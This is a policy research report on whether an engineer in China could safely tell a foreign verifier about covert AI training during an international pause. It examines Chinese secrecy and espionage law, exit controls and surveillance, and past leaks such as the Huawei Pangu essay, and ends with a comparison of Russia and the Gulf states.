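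A Shanghai case gives some idea of how courts apply this article. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Conviction Under China's Version of the Economic Espionage Act* translates the summary the court published in April 2024. The defendant, whom the court named only as Zheng, had worked as an equipment engineer at a data-storage company until 2020 and had signed confidentiality agreements. He later advised clients through an expert network, a business that sells interviews with people who know an industry. In February 2022 he gave a telephone interview to a consultancy with foreign shareholders and passed on what he knew and what he had learned from former colleagues.

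Zheng had earned 2,062.40 yuan, roughly $300. The Shanghai state security bureau detained him that September, and the court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison and fined him 10,000 yuan. He confessed and did not appeal. The summary does not identify the companies or describe the information, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive it was.

According to the court, a person can be guilty without being told that the recipient is foreign, if they should have known and did not care. Recipients in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan count as foreign, and so do the Chinese branches of foreign organisations, so the engineer could not avoid the charge by speaking to a verifier's office in Beijing instead of writing abroad. Sending no documents might not help either, since Zheng gave his information by telephone.

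A defence lawyer could point to differences from Zheng's case. Zheng was paid, gathered information from former colleagues and helped companies in the same business as his old employer. The court also described the information as the product of the company's creative work and important to its competitiveness. The fact that a training run exists reveals little about how to build the model. But rivals would pay to know that a competitor was secretly training a larger model, and a developer hiding the run would have kept it confidential.

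The engineer could also face the ordinary trade-secret offence in Article 219, which applies regardless of who receives the information. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Long, Liu and Jin, 2026), a disclosure has especially serious consequences if the company's losses or the offender's illegal gains exceed 3 million yuan. A company forced to abandon a large training run could easily claim losses above that amount. A court would have to decide whether the cost of abandoning a run the company should not have started counts as a loss.

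Data rules add less to the danger. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, and regulates how people in China transmit and provide it. The law would clearly matter if the engineer attached logs from the cluster, but it fits a one-sentence message from memory less well. It also forbids people to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, though a verifier may not be a law-enforcement agency.

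Finally, the employer could dismiss the engineer and sue for breach of contract. If prosecutors did not charge the engineer, this might be the main consequence. It could still be serious, since other developers might refuse to hire someone known for reporting an employer to foreigners.

### What could the engineer contest in court?

Chinese courts hear cases involving state secrets in private. In national security cases, a defence lawyer needs the investigators' permission to meet a detained client during the investigation. The engineer could still argue that they did not send the message, did not know the recipient was foreign or did not know the information mattered to national security. If the press had already reported the run, the defence could argue that it was no longer secret.

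An official finding that the run was a state secret would be much harder to dispute. The State Secrets Law and the court's interpretation leave this question to the secrecy administration, and neither mentions a right to an independent assessment. The 2025 rules provide for objections to a classification only from state bodies and other organisations. The engineer could more easily challenge an administrative penalty under the Counter-Espionage Law by requesting a hearing, asking for the decision to be reconsidered and then suing.

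None of the offences in the table has an exception for disclosures in the public interest. The Counter-Espionage Law forbids retaliation against people who report abuses by state security officers, but only if they report to a Chinese authority. The same law lets courts reduce or waive the punishment of someone who surrenders voluntarily, but it does not offer leniency for having made an accurate report.

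The closest thing to a public-interest defence is the necessity rule in Article 21 of the Criminal Law. It excuses a person who causes harm as the only way to avert a present danger to the state, the public or other people. The engineer could argue that the model was dangerous and that only foreign pressure would stop the training. Prosecutors would reply that the danger was speculative and that the engineer could have reported it within China. China's new channels for reporting AI ethics violations would strengthen that reply, even if a domestic report would have gone to the people responsible for the training.

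Charging the engineer with revealing a secret training run would also be a problem for the government, because it would suggest that the run existed. The authorities could avoid this by keeping the charge vague or using a different one. The verifier might then learn only that an engineer had gone to prison for a national security offence, and not whether the case was related to the report.

### Would it still be a crime if China had signed a pause?

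Article 111 of China's Criminal Law would probably still apply during a pause, unless China also changed its own laws. A promise by companies or a joint statement by political leaders would not change the Criminal Law. A ratified treaty would carry more weight, but it would not by itself repeal Article 111.

Article 9 of China's Criminal Law, in the older text reproduced in Warnath Group's *China Criminal Code* (2015), lets China apply the law to crimes specified in treaties it has joined. If a pause treaty made covert training a crime, Article 9 could help China prosecute the managers who ordered it, but it would not protect the engineer who exposed them.

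The engineer's best argument would be that Article 111 punishes only people who provide information "illegally". If China had agreed that staff could speak to the verifier, doing so might no longer be illegal. The State Secrets Law already allows organisations to give state secrets to foreigners if they follow the relevant regulations, so China could lawfully declare its data centres and training runs to a verifier. But this permission is for organisations, so an employee who contradicted the official declaration would be acting without it.

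The 2025 rules do not expressly prohibit a government from classifying its own violation, though the engineer might also argue that it cannot. They do forbid officials to classify matters that the public needs to know about or that the law requires them to publish, and State Council (2024) regulations contain a similar ban. A Chinese law requiring developers to publish every run above the limit would therefore help the engineer. But a treaty is more likely to require confidential declarations to a verifier, which these bans would not clearly cover.

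A treaty could make more information secret. The State Secrets Law covers matters that China has an obligation to other countries to keep secret, and a pause would probably require all sides to protect what inspectors learned about data centres and models. An engineer who revealed that a site's official figures were false might then be disclosing information that was secret partly because of the treaty.

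A government that wanted the pause to work could decide not to prosecute, especially if the company had deceived it too. But it might resent an engineer who told foreigners before giving Chinese officials a chance to act. The engineer would have to guess the government's attitude before reporting, and a wrong guess could mean years in prison.

To remove that uncertainty, the legislature would have to state that telling a named verifier about a suspected breach is not an offence under Articles 111, 219 or 219-1. It could limit the exception to facts such as the location, size and dates of a training run, so that code and model weights stay protected. The exception would also have to cover honest mistakes, since an engineer who sees only part of a project may misunderstand what it is for.

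The secrecy rules would need a matching change to stop officials from classifying a prohibited run to hide it from the verifier, and to stop the secrecy administration from declaring it a state secret later. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, writes the secrecy lists for military matters. Unless it accepted the same limit, a developer could move the run to a military site and the engineer would lose the protection.

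The Counter-Espionage Law would have to make clear that contact with the verifier is not collusion, that answering its questions is not accepting a task and that its rewards are not illegal gains. China might agree to this for an international body, but it is hard to imagine any state doing so for a rival's intelligence service. The legislature would also have to invalidate confidentiality clauses that prevented staff from reporting, or employers could still sue them.

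Foreign governments could check whether China had passed these amendments, because its statutes are public. They would find it harder to check whether the secrecy lists had changed. Even a well-written exception might not protect the engineer from a different charge, such as unauthorised access to the computer system on which the run appeared.

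## How do travel controls and pressure on relatives affect the choice to report?

The safest way for an engineer in China to tell a foreign verifier about covert training would be to leave the country with close family and speak afterwards. Leaving has become harder for leading AI staff since early 2025, and for some of their families since September 2026. The controls are reportedly meant to keep technology and talent in China. No report suggests that officials had whistleblowers in mind, but the controls make it harder for them to leave too.

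### From advice to approval

China has long controlled the travel of people with sensitive knowledge. The Straits Times notes that state-owned companies hold their senior executives' passports, and that leading university researchers and nuclear scientists have faced restrictions for years. Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* cites a 2023 Reuters report that China had tightened limits on private trips by civil servants and staff of state-linked companies, and was scrutinizing their foreign contacts more closely. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, describes the focus on AI and the extension to private companies as new.

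China's controls on AI researchers' and executives' travel began as advice, without a formal ban. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang had warned leading AI researchers and executives against visiting the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* gives the reported reasons: travellers might reveal how far China had got, or the United States might detain them as leverage in negotiations.

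In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff. If the report is right, those employees have to ask their employer before going abroad, and during a pause that employer might be hiding the training run.

The exit bans on two of Manus's founders came next. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) dates them to March 2026.

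Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Its sources said officials were choosing people based on their importance to the country as well as their seniority and employer. Some private-sector engineers had already been reporting their foreign trips to the authorities, though they did not necessarily need permission.

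New exit rules took effect on 15 September. Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The report, which The Business Times ran as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), describes this as a new requirement, not an outright ban. Two of its sources said government departments had already notified several people.

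### What the September rules allow

The exit rules are published, unlike the approval lists. Premier Li Qiang signed them on 22 July as State Council Decree No. 841, and Xinhua published the text nine days later (*中华人民共和国国务院令 第841号*, 2026). Article 4 gives officials three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving the country.

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
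| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the government of the person's home province after diplomats or others have verified the facts | 6 months to 3 years after the person returns |
| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central department | None stated |

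An engineer who met a verifier abroad and then came home might fall under the rule on illegal activity abroad. If officials had good evidence of the meeting, they would probably prosecute, and criminal suspects cannot leave China anyway. An exit ban would be more useful when officials suspected a meeting but could not prove what the engineer had said.

The technology rule applies less well to a short warning. Chinese regulations define a technology export as a transfer of technology through trade, investment or cooperation, and reporting that a training run exists doesn't transfer any. An engineer who explained how the cluster worked in order to be believed would be at greater risk, and this risk may grow. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports, including technologies for large models, AI agents and computing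 clusters. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would stay off the list, but the details of a covert run are unlikely to be public.

Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), a commentary by lawyers, explains that the decree's technology rule requires a violation, that a person's job or employer is not enough, and that the decree creates no general system of exit approvals. Some press coverage makes the decree sound broader than it is. Outlook India, for example, writes that it allows exit bans on people who merely possess sensitive knowledge.

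An older law gives officials more discretion. Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) lets central departments bar any citizen from leaving the country who "may endanger national security or interests", in Human Rights Watch's translation. The person need not have broken a rule. Officials could have used this power against an engineer long before September 2026.

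Article 6 of the decree requires the department that imposes a ban to give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis, and of how to seek redress, but it does not name the remedy. Under China's general administrative law, a person can usually ask for a decision to be reconsidered and then sue, but a central department reconsiders its own decisions. The department can also withhold notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might first learn of a ban at the airport. ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) quotes Georgetown law professor Mark Jia, who warns that national security is now so broad a term that people could easily lose "even these basic procedural protections".

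Chinese officials say the critics have misread the rules. Three State Council departments said the exit provisions address cross-border gambling, telecom fraud and the illegal transfer of technology abroad. Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) reports a similar assurance from the immigration administration. Officials may also "dissuade" people from going to the most dangerous destinations. HK01's *中國9月15日出入境新規引關注* reports a promise that anyone they dissuade will get written reasons and can appeal. The text ties this power to dangers such as war, crime and disease, so it should not affect a trip to Geneva or Singapore.

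It is not yet clear how officials will use the decree. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian, quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), says outsiders will learn this only from actual cases.

### Who needs approval?

Nobody outside the government seems to know how many AI staff need travel approval. Bloomberg's sources could not say how senior a person had to be or which jobs might be added, and the industry ministry did not reply to Bloomberg's questions. The reports would fit a list of a few dozen founders and chief scientists, or one that included several hundred engineers. The sources said officials planned to add more people over time. It is also unclear whether the family requirement applies to everyone on the list.

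The reports do not identify a legal basis for the approvals either. Article 12 could provide one, since officials could threaten to bar anyone who travelled without asking. The law is clearer for classified work, because the State Secrets Law requires people whose posts involve state secrets to get approval before going abroad and restricts their travel for a period after they leave the post.

Whether staff could travel during a covert run would depend partly on who ordered it. If the central government ordered the run and classified it, everyone with cleared access would need permission to travel, whether or not they were on the list that Bloomberg described, and they would still need it for some time after resigning. If a company was hiding the run from Beijing, its staff would not hold classified posts because of it. Most could probably travel as before, apart from the prominent ones and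 any whose passports the company kept.

### Why leaving first matters

Suppose an engineer on the approval list wants to speak to the verifier at a conference in Singapore. The engineer has to tell officials the destination and dates, and perhaps whom they will meet. If, a month later, the verifier asks Beijing about the data centre, investigators can start with the people who were recently abroad. Staff who only have to report their trips leave the same record.

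A cover story for the trip can also cause problems. Article 3 of the decree requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons when they apply, and lets immigration officers ask for documents and electronic data. An engineer who really attends a conference has given a true reason, though an incomplete one. But officers can refuse the trip if the engineer invented the conference, and a friend who writes a false invitation faces a fine of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan.

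They could meet in China instead, but foreigners have reason to be careful there. In July 2025, China stopped an American federal employee from leaving, according to Human Rights Watch. AFP reports that authorities in Yunnan detained the American political analyst Min Zin in June 2026. China says he was suspected of breaking its law, and the US government calls the detention wrongful. Neither case involved AI, but a verifier would consider both before sending someone to meet an engineer privately.

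China can also keep foreign experts out. Article 5 of the decree is about refusing visas or entry to foreigners whom China has blacklisted, as the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) shows. Human Rights Watch misreads it as allowing exit bans on them. Either way, a blacklisted specialist would be unlikely to meet Chinese engineers at a workshop in Beijing.

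Without a private meeting, the engineer has to write or call, which is riskier and less persuasive. In person, a verifier can ask what the engineer saw and what they only inferred, and can explain what protection is available. A short anonymous message allows none of this, and the verifier may not be able to tell it from a hoax.

An engineer who can travel alone may still be able to report from abroad, but cannot safely stay there if a spouse and child need permission to follow. Applying for the whole family at once could look like emigration. Officials could approve the engineer's trip and refuse the others, and the engineer would understand, without any explicit threat, that the family was being kept behind as leverage. Even an offer of asylum for the family would help only if they could leave the country.

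So far the reports describe this requirement only for certain executives, who are also the most likely to have approved a covert run. Engineers who might object to the run may have families who can travel freely. But their parents and siblings would usually stay behind, and many engineers would not want to leave China for good over a breach of a training limit.

Senior staff know the most, but travel controls make their silence especially weak evidence that developers are complying with a pause. The controls themselves are not a sign of cheating, because China introduced them before any pause and for a purpose that many states share. The United States, for example, requires people with security clearances to report private foreign trips in advance.

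The controls could also lead to a few more reports. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important, and those who stay may resent having to ask permission for a family holiday. But engineers who left early would know less about later projects, and resentment alone is unlikely to make someone risk prison.

### Monitoring and pressure on relatives

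An engineer who cannot travel has to report by phone or computer, and the Chinese state is well placed to monitor both. Users must register phone numbers and most online accounts under their real names, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. China blocked the encrypted messaging app Signal in 2021, and in 2024 Apple removed it and WhatsApp from its Chinese app store on the government's orders.

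WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, is a poor alternative. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that WeChat analysed documents and images sent between accounts registered outside China and used the results to improve its censorship of accounts registered in China. A conversation with a cousin in Canada would therefore not be private, even if the cousin had a Canadian account.

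This evidence does not show that officials read every AI engineer's messages. Many Chinese developers use virtual private networks to reach foreign software and research, so an encrypted connection abroad is ordinary for them and may attract little attention. A careful person with a personal device could probably get one message out. But the engineer cannot know how likely detection is, and even a small chance matters a great deal when the sentence could be ten years. Each further exchange with the verifier adds to the risk.

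There is good evidence that Chinese authorities pressure the relatives of critics abroad. In 2024 Amnesty International published interviews with 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong living in Europe and North America. Some said that after they joined protests or criticised the government, officials approached their families in China. The reported threats included loss of passports, jobs and pensions.

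Journalists who exposed a hidden state programme have suffered more. Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur reporter in Washington, covered the mass detention camps in Xinjiang for Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. In 2018 she said the authorities had detained more than twenty of her relatives.

These cases apply only partly to AI engineers. Hoja's relatives lived in a region where the state was already detaining huge numbers of people, and the students had spoken in public. Most AI engineers in China belong to the Han majority and have no record of dissent, and one who reported in confidence might never be identified. Pressure on relatives also works best on people who keep speaking, by giving them a reason to stop. It would prevent little further disclosure by an engineer who had already reported in a single message.

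A verifier, however, would want more than one message. It might need the engineer to answer questions for months or testify before other governments, and pressure on the family could end that cooperation or lead the engineer to retract the report. China would also consider the engineer a criminal suspect, so its pursuit of fugitives is a closer comparison than its treatment of student protesters. For example, China had accused Xu Jin, a former official from Wuhan, of corruption. American prosecutors said people acting for Chinese officials flew his elderly father to New Jersey in 2017 to press Xu to return.

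There is no well-documented case of Chinese authorities punishing an AI engineer's family for a disclosure about training, possibly because no such disclosure has come to light. An engineer deciding whether to report would have to judge from what has happened to other people, and could reasonably fear for a parent's pension even if the government had no plan to interfere with it.

### Junior staff and Chinese researchers abroad

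Most junior staff at Chinese AI developers can probably still travel. The reported approval requirements apply to people of strategic importance, and the decree does not stop an ordinary engineer from taking a holiday in Thailand. Since a verifier needs only one report, the thousands who can travel might seem to matter far more than the few hundred who cannot.

This argument is strong when a company is cheating alone. A cluster technician who noticed an unexplained job could fly out as a tourist and speak to the verifier in a hotel. The technician might recognise the run as easily as the chief scientist could, and would attract much less attention.

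It is weaker when the state is involved. Officials could put everyone who worked on the project on the approval list, or classify the project and rely on the State Secrets Law. The people still free to travel would then mostly be those who knew nothing about the project. A junior employee who went abroad would have to choose between returning home, where investigators might later identify them, and starting again in another country without the reputation that helps a famous researcher find a job.

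If several hundred engineers at one developer suddenly stopped attending foreign conferences, the verifier might notice and would have reason to ask why. But Beijing could truthfully say that it was protecting valuable technology, and a visa dispute or a busy product launch could also explain the absences.

Many Chinese AI researchers already live abroad. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China. Some have former classmates at DeepSeek or Alibaba and could pass a warning to a verifier in confidence. They would also know whether a colleague's claim made technical sense.

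A researcher in California has not seen the cluster in Guizhou and can give only a second-hand account, which is harder to check. Someone inside the project still has to tell the researcher about it, perhaps over a monitored channel, and the researcher may have parents in China too. Staff at the newest developers may also have fewer contacts abroad. A 2025 study by the Hoover Institution at Stanford found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers it could trace had never studied or worked outside China.

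Staff at the foreign offices of Chinese companies may be better placed to report, because some use the same internal systems as their colleagues in China. An engineer in Singapore who saw a suspicious training job on a shared dashboard could report it without passing through Chinese border control. However, a company that planned to cheat would have reason to keep the job off that dashboard.

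## What have insiders at Chinese technology companies disclosed so far?

Information about hidden work at Chinese technology companies sometimes comes out. In July 2025 a person claiming to work on Huawei's AI models accused colleagues of secretly building them from competitors' models. Internal files from two companies that sell hacking or censorship tools to governments have leaked since 2024, and foreign journalists often quote unnamed people with knowledge of Chinese AI developers. No pause has been in force, so none of these disclosures was about a broken training limit. The Huawei case comes closest because the colleagues allegedly misrepresented how they had trained their models.

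### The Huawei essay

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, one of its Pangu AI models, for anyone to download. On 4 July an unknown group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft. The group claimed that Huawei had built the model by enlarging and retraining Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day.

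In the early hours of 6 July, a long Chinese essay titled *盘古之殇*, roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu", appeared on GitHub. The author claimed to work on the Pangu team at Noah's Ark and gave details that colleagues would recognise, such as managers' names, the military-style names of units and the crayfish once served on a working Saturday in Suzhou. That afternoon, someone copied the text to a Chinese web-hosting forum.

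The author accused another group at Huawei, the Small Model Lab, of passing off competitors' models as its own at least three times. In the earliest case, the lab said it had improved Huawei's own 135-billion-parameter model with brief extra training. Colleagues who examined the result concluded that it came from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B. The new model had 82 layers, while Huawei's old one had 107, and its code still contained the name Qwen. According to the author, Huawei supplied this model to outside customers.

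The author had heard from colleagues that the lab trained its next model, Pangu Pro MoE, on dirty data to remove traces of Qwen, and believed that this took enough computing power to train a similar model from scratch. The lab then allegedly built a 718-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-V3 and loaded it from a folder still named "deepseekv3". The author said that another Huawei team had honestly trained models of both sizes on the company's own Ascend chips.

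Many people at Huawei reportedly knew about the first case, including some in its phone and cloud divisions. Members of the author's team wanted to report it through the company's business-conduct channel, but the author had heard that managers stopped them. More senior managers later found out and did nothing, which the author believed was because they also benefited from the good results. Some of the best engineers left for competitors such as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot. When the author asked departing colleagues whether they would expose the practice on Huawei's staff forum, one answered that it would waste time and might make life worse for those who stayed.

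The author had also kept quiet for fear of losing a job that supported a family. After HonestAGI's paper came out, Huawei asked staff to help work out a public response, and the author spoke out because they could not bear to watch the company cover up what had happened. A verifier might prompt similar disclosures by publishing its suspicions about a data centre, since staff who had said nothing for months would then have to help deny them.

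### What outsiders could check

HonestAGI's evidence came from the model itself. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the group's paper (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), examined attention matrices, the sets of numbers that determine how a model relates words to one another. It measured how widely the numbers were spread in each layer and compared the pattern across layers with those of other models. The average correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, but some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so a high score could partly reflect similar training methods.

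Later work suggests that the method is sound. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that the earlier method classified 99.6% of cases correctly on a standard test of whether models are related. They list Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin" and stress that their own method, which compares models differently, is not designed for making direct accusations.

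Huawei's published code also contained an Alibaba copyright notice naming the Qwen team, TMTPost reported. The notice is weaker evidence, because companies often reuse open-source code and it does not show that Huawei copied the trained model. Huawei said it had followed the licences for any outside code. It also said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to the Reuters report in The Mainstream, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. Huawei issued the statement a day before the essay appeared, so it did not address the author's claims about the other models or the blocked report.

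Outsiders could not check most of those claims. The author did not publish internal records, for fear that Huawei's information-security staff would trace them, and admitted that part of the account came from colleagues. Outsiders also had no copy of the other two models at the time. The two sources may not be independent. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI, and nobody has shown whether its members knew the essay's author. Someone later deleted the group's analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

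The allegation about Pangu Pro MoE is therefore plausible, but the only evidence for the essay's other claims is one anonymous person's word. A report of covert training would usually be as hard to check as those claims, because a developer hiding a run would not publish the resulting model. Without the model, a verifier would need details such as the building, the dates and the number of chips, as well as permission to inspect the site.

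### What happened to the author?

The author promised to post regularly to show that they were safe, and did so at least three times. In the first note, which is undated, the author reported being safe for now but thought that Huawei was investigating and collecting names. In the last, the author reported still being safe and planned to post less often to avoid bothering people. The author's identity and later fate are not publicly known.

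Huawei may know who the author is, even though the public does not. The author announced a plan to resign and said they were asking to have their name removed from some of the Pangu technical reports. If this was true, Huawei could identify them by checking who had made that request.

One reader on the forum worried that the author would become "the second 251", a reference to former Huawei employee Li Hongyuan. Police held Li for 251 days from December 2018 after Huawei accused him of extortion in a dispute over severance pay. Li said he had earlier reported fraud in his department. Prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, and he received state compensation. Huawei said it had a right to report suspected crimes and that Li could sue. Huawei employees who knew of the case could see that a dispute with the company might lead to months in detention, even without a conviction.

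The essay may have affected Huawei. The company reorganised the Pangu team in 2025, and *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the plagiarism claims damaged the brand. The executive who took over the models that autumn later admitted that they had not performed well enough, which alone could explain the reorganisation. No regulator is known to have investigated. A former director of Noah's Ark has since founded a start-up that investors valued at $100 million, according to *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding* (Li, 2026).

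### Leaks from companies that work for the state

The Huawei essay concerned a commercial embarrassment. Two document leaks exposed work closer to state security.

In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 500 files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that sold hacking services to Chinese police, intelligence and military customers. The files included contracts, product manuals and staff chat messages, and showed that the company had targeted governments across Asia and beyond. Two employees told the Associated Press that i-Soon and the police were investigating how the files had leaked. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees over hacking, which supports what the files showed about the business.

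The person who posted i-Soon's files has never been publicly identified. The poster complained that the company was deceiving its government clients, and some chat messages in the files contained complaints about low pay. Both are consistent with a leak by an angry employee, but a competitor or a hacker might have chosen the same material to hurt the company.

The other leak came from Geedge Networks, a company linked to Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. In September 2025 a group of researchers, journalists and human rights organisations, including Amnesty International, published findings from more than 100,000 of the company's documents. The group found that Geedge had supplied censorship and surveillance technology to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and had worked in Xinjiang. Nobody has publicly established whether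 an employee or a hacker took the files.

These leaks were much easier to verify than the Huawei essay, because investigators could compare thousands of documents with one another and with outside evidence. They also show that companies doing sensitive work for the Chinese state can lose control of their records. A stolen procurement file could reveal a secret data centre to a verifier just as well as an employee could. But if hackers were responsible, the leaks are not evidence of whether staff would speak, and they could not help a verifier interpret silence from staff.

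### A warning meant for colleagues

The best-known recent example of a Chinese employee passing on a warning that local authorities did not want spread comes from outside the technology industry. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private WeChat group that several patients from a seafood market had an illness like SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. He asked them to keep it among themselves, but screenshots soon circulated online. On 3 January 2020, police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false information.

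Li caught the new coronavirus, published the reprimand at the end of January and died on 7 February. After a public outcry, the central government sent investigators, who reported in March that some of his information was inaccurate, but that he had not meant to disturb public order and the police had been wrong to reprimand him. Wuhan's police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family, and in April the authorities named him a martyr.

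The police punished Li for a message to people he trusted, not for trying to tell foreigners anything. An engineer who found a training job suspicious might begin the same way. The central government could easily correct the injustice to Li by blaming local police, but it would have no such reason to vindicate an engineer who exposed a run it had ordered itself. Even in Li's case, the reversal took 11 weeks, by which time the virus had spread around the world.

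### GitHub and the foreign press

The Huawei essay and the i-Soon files both appeared on GitHub. Chinese programmers need the site for their work, so blocking it would be disruptive. In 2019 they used it to protest against "996", a schedule of 9am to 9pm, six days a week, and to name companies that imposed it. The Economist's *Office workers in China organise a rare online labour movement* describes GitHub as one of the few unpatrolled places where they could air such complaints. Zhen's *Social Coding Platform as Digital Enclave* (2021) treats it as a protected space for Chinese developers' debates.

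That protection is limited. Liao (2019), in *Domestic browsers reportedly censor GitHub page on which workers air workplace grievances*, reported signs that browsers from Tencent and other Chinese companies were blocking the protest page. According to The World of Chinese's *Tech Thursday*, GitHub has also complied with Chinese government requests to hide some content from users on the mainland. A verifier outside China could still read a post hidden from mainland users, and the engineer would not need to contact the verifier. But the verifier's staff would have to notice the post, and they would have no safe way to ask the engineer questions.

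Other insiders may have spoken to foreign journalists. For example, the reports that AI staff need permission to travel relied on people who spoke anonymously about unpublished official instructions. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had struggled to train a new model on Huawei chips. That December, The Information reported, also from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model with banned Nvidia chips smuggled into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such an operation.

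The smuggling report closely parallels covert training because it concerned hidden computing power at a leading developer. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned Nvidia chips, but would not say how the government knew. The information could have come from an employee, a supplier, intercepted messages or something else, so the statement does not show whether anyone inside DeepSeek was willing to talk.

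By October 2026 no insider at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu or ByteDance appears to have published an account like the Huawei essay. Staff at these companies may have had less to expose or been more afraid.

| Case | Subject | Route | Anonymity | Delay | Outcome for the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Pangu, 2025 | Alleged copying of competitors' models | Essay on GitHub | Anonymous; claimed to be an employee | Probably about a year after the first alleged copy | Said they were safe; later fate unknown |
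| i-Soon, 2024 | Hacking for state customers | Files on GitHub | Unknown; may not be an insider | Up to several years for older files | Unknown; police investigated |
| Geedge, 2025 | Censorship systems sold at home and abroad | Files given to researchers and journalists | Unknown; may not be an insider | Up to several years for older files | Unknown |
| Li Wenliang, 2019–20 | A new SARS-like illness | Private WeChat group | Named | Within days | Reprimanded; cleared after his death |
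| Press reports on AI developers, 2025–26 | Travel limits, training problems, smuggled chips | Foreign journalists | Known to the journalists at most | Unclear | Unknown |

### How similar would a report of covert training be?

The Huawei essay is the best guide to how an AI engineer might behave, if its author was genuine. According to the essay, engineers could tell that the official account of a model was false from its layers, code and folder names. An engineer might discover covert training in the same way, by noticing a computing job whose label does not match its size. The author had a moral motive, and colleagues had already tried to report the problem internally.

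But many people knew, and as far as the public record shows, nobody spoke openly for about a year. The first person to do so spoke only after outsiders had raised the subject. The essay also carried less legal risk than disclosing a state-backed run would, because it alleged fraud inside a company and did not go to a foreign government. If engineers were that slow to reveal copied models, a verifier should expect a state secret to stay hidden longer, so a few months of silence would be very weak evidence that no covert run existed.

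The author's patriotism is another reason for caution. The author writes with great pride about the team that trained a model on Chinese chips, and hoped Huawei would learn from the scandal and make the best models and chips in the world. Copying a competitor's model went against that hope. A secret run that put China ahead during a pause might not, and some engineers would see hiding it as a service to their country. Others might still object because they thought the model was dangerous or because China had promised to pause. An engineer in the United States could feel the same conflict.

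A covert training run could also be more tightly compartmentalised than Huawei's work was. Huawei's models had to work in phones and cloud services, so engineers in other departments handled them and noticed what they were.

These cases don't show how often insiders try to report. A successful leak becomes public, but an engineer who is caught before sending a message, or whom a manager talks out of it, usually leaves no trace. Outsiders would not know about the team that wanted to report the first Huawei model if the essay had never appeared. For every disclosure in the table, there could be one failed attempt or a hundred. The cases show that secrets can get out of Chinese technology companies, but a verifier cannot use them to estimate how likely a particular training run is to be exposed.

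## How do the risks differ in Russia and the Gulf states?

An engineer in Moscow who told a foreign verifier about covert training could go to prison for at least 12 years. Engineers in Abu Dhabi are more likely to be foreigners, who could fly home and report from there. A report about covert training in the Gulf might matter more, because the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are buying enough chips for very large training runs, while Russia has struggled to get them.

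### Which developers could break a pause?

The answer depends on the limit in the agreement. One possible benchmark is 10^26 arithmetic operations, the amount of training above which California's frontier AI law applies. Leading American developers have probably passed it already. The table gives rough estimates of how long several systems would take to reach it if every chip worked on the same run at 40% of its theoretical speed.

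| System | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis, a supercomputer of the Russian firm Yandex | 1,592 Nvidia A100s | 16 years |
| First phase of the latest Nvidia deal of Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company | About 6,000 B300s | 7 months |
| Chips that Washington approved in 2025 for Humain and for G42, its Emirati counterpart | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | 5 weeks |
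| First 200 megawatts of a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi | Perhaps 86,000 similar chips | 2 weeks |

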